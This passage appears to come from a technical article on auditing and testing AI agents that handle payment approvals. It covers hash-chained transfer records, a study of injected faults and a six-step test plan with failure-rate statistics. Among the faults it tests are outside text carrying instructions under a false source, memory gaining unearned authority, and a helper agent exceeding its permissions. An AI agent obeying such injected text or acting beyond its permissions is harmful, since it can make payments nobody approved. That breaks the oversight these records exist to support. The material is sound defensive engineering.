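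| Snapshots | For actions and rollbacks, the versions of the environment, conversation, memory and server cache | Checkpoint 12 and the current cache session |

The digest in the first group links the records into a hash chain, like the one that protects LoopHarness's memory log. Ordinary software writes the records because a model's account of what it read or why it acted might be inaccurate. The agent can't modify the store that holds them. An operator could still rewrite the whole store, so the newest digest also belongs in the second database, along with the newest checkpoint's digest.

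*Guarded Commits* (2026) also uses such a ledger before the action runs. The component that performs the action compares the action with the approval in the ledger. This check is necessary when the agent's process already holds the credential, because the agent could otherwise act without waiting for the reviewer. The design covers decisions made by a person, reused from an earlier case or made automatically, and an auditor will want to know which kind allowed a payment.

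Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with deliberate faults. There were 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault:

- outside text that contained instructions and a false source;
- a user's constraint that disappeared during compaction;
- a memory that gained authority its source didn't have;
- an approval used again after a rollback;
- a rollback that left old data in the model server's cache;
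- a helper agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the correct step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard trace of agent events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code and a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

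The code-only checks missed constraints that a summary had reworded. Removing the input and output fields reduced the share of faults traced correctly from 98.3% to 48.3%, and removing the approval and cache details reduced it to 65.0%.

The researchers chose faults that their records were meant to reveal, so the detection rate in a real company could be much lower. An action outside the recorded paths would also not appear in the records. The overhead is low, though. A record averaged 524 bytes, and recording added less than 0.1 milliseconds at the median for each type of transfer, not counting checks by a model. The records can store digests instead of private text, with the full invoices and messages in a separate store with stricter access.

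### An ordered test plan

The company needs a simulated bank that runs as a separate program and keeps its record of payments when the agent restarts. After each test, the company compares the bank's payments with the approval ledger and the audit record. It should start with the tests that are easiest to repeat, because a basic fault there could make later results hard to interpret.

1. **Alter the state.** Change one field of the saved payment at a time, including the account, amount, expiry and run number. The software should reject each copy before it builds any objects from it, and the bank should receive nothing. An unchanged copy must still work, or software that rejects everything would pass.

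2. **Restore an old copy.** Let the payment finish, then put back the checkpoint from before it, with its valid MAC. Leave the bank and approval ledger as they are. This creates what Wu and colleagues call an unrecorded external effect. The software should reject the old copy or find the existing receipt. In a second test, restore the approval ledger from the same backup, since that could make a used approval available again.

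3. **Change a premise.** Change the supplier's account before the manager opens the request, and in another run just before the payment. Also withdraw the approval and lower the manager's limit. Each change should stop the payment, or lead to a new request if it comes before the decision. A new contact name should not stop it.

4. **Answer twice at once.** Make 2, 4 and 16 processes wait for a common signal and then send the same approval. Give the payment step a realistic duration, and spread some of the arrivals over a longer period than that. The ledger should show one use and the bank one payment. Then send "approve" and "reject" together. In Khan's tests with different answers, LangGraph acted on both, but only one decision should count.

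5. **Kill the process at each step.** List every write to storage and every call to the bank, then kill the process before and after each one. Restart the run in a new process. It should finish with one payment, or show the payment as "unknown" until someone has checked. Also kill the process while it waits for the manager.

6. **Upgrade the code during the wait.** Pause the run, install the new version and then approve. Include a renamed step, a changed tool and a new security check. Then try returning to the old version. LangChain warns that Deep Agents, its toolkit for complex tasks, writes checkpoints in version 0.6.0 that earlier versions can't read. The company would need to convert or discard those runs before going back.

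The company should also check that each test can fail. For example, if it removes the unique key from the approval claim, the fourth test should report several payments. Khan made eight deliberate changes to LangGraph's source code, one at a time, and the tests detected all eight.

Test results apply only to the exact software versions tested. In an early trial, CrewAI wrote no checkpoint files, but it did when Khan ran the same configuration with a fixed set of library versions. Two other faults appeared in LangGraph's 1.1 releases and were gone by 1.2.9. The company should therefore save the list of versions with the results and repeat the test plan after every framework update.

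### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the simultaneous-answer test fails with probability p each time. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a clean result rules out that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For n = 300, it is just under 1%.

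| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten clean repetitions of Khan's repair would therefore be weak evidence on their own. The stronger evidence is that the database accepts only one row with a given key, and that the duplicates returned whenever Khan switched the claim off. For 40 clean runs with real models, Khan uses a slightly more cautious formula and gives an upper limit of 9% on the failure rate.

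The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. If killing the process at a certain line always gives the same result, repeating that test 300 times adds almost nothing. Killing the process at other lines is more useful. Repetition does help when testing for races between processes, especially if arrival times, step durations and server loads vary.

The 1% failure rate also applies only to approvals that arrive twice at the same moment, so the rate per payment depends on how often that happens. If it happens to one approval in 500, one payment in 50,000 would be duplicated. If the browser sends every approval twice, one in 100 would be.
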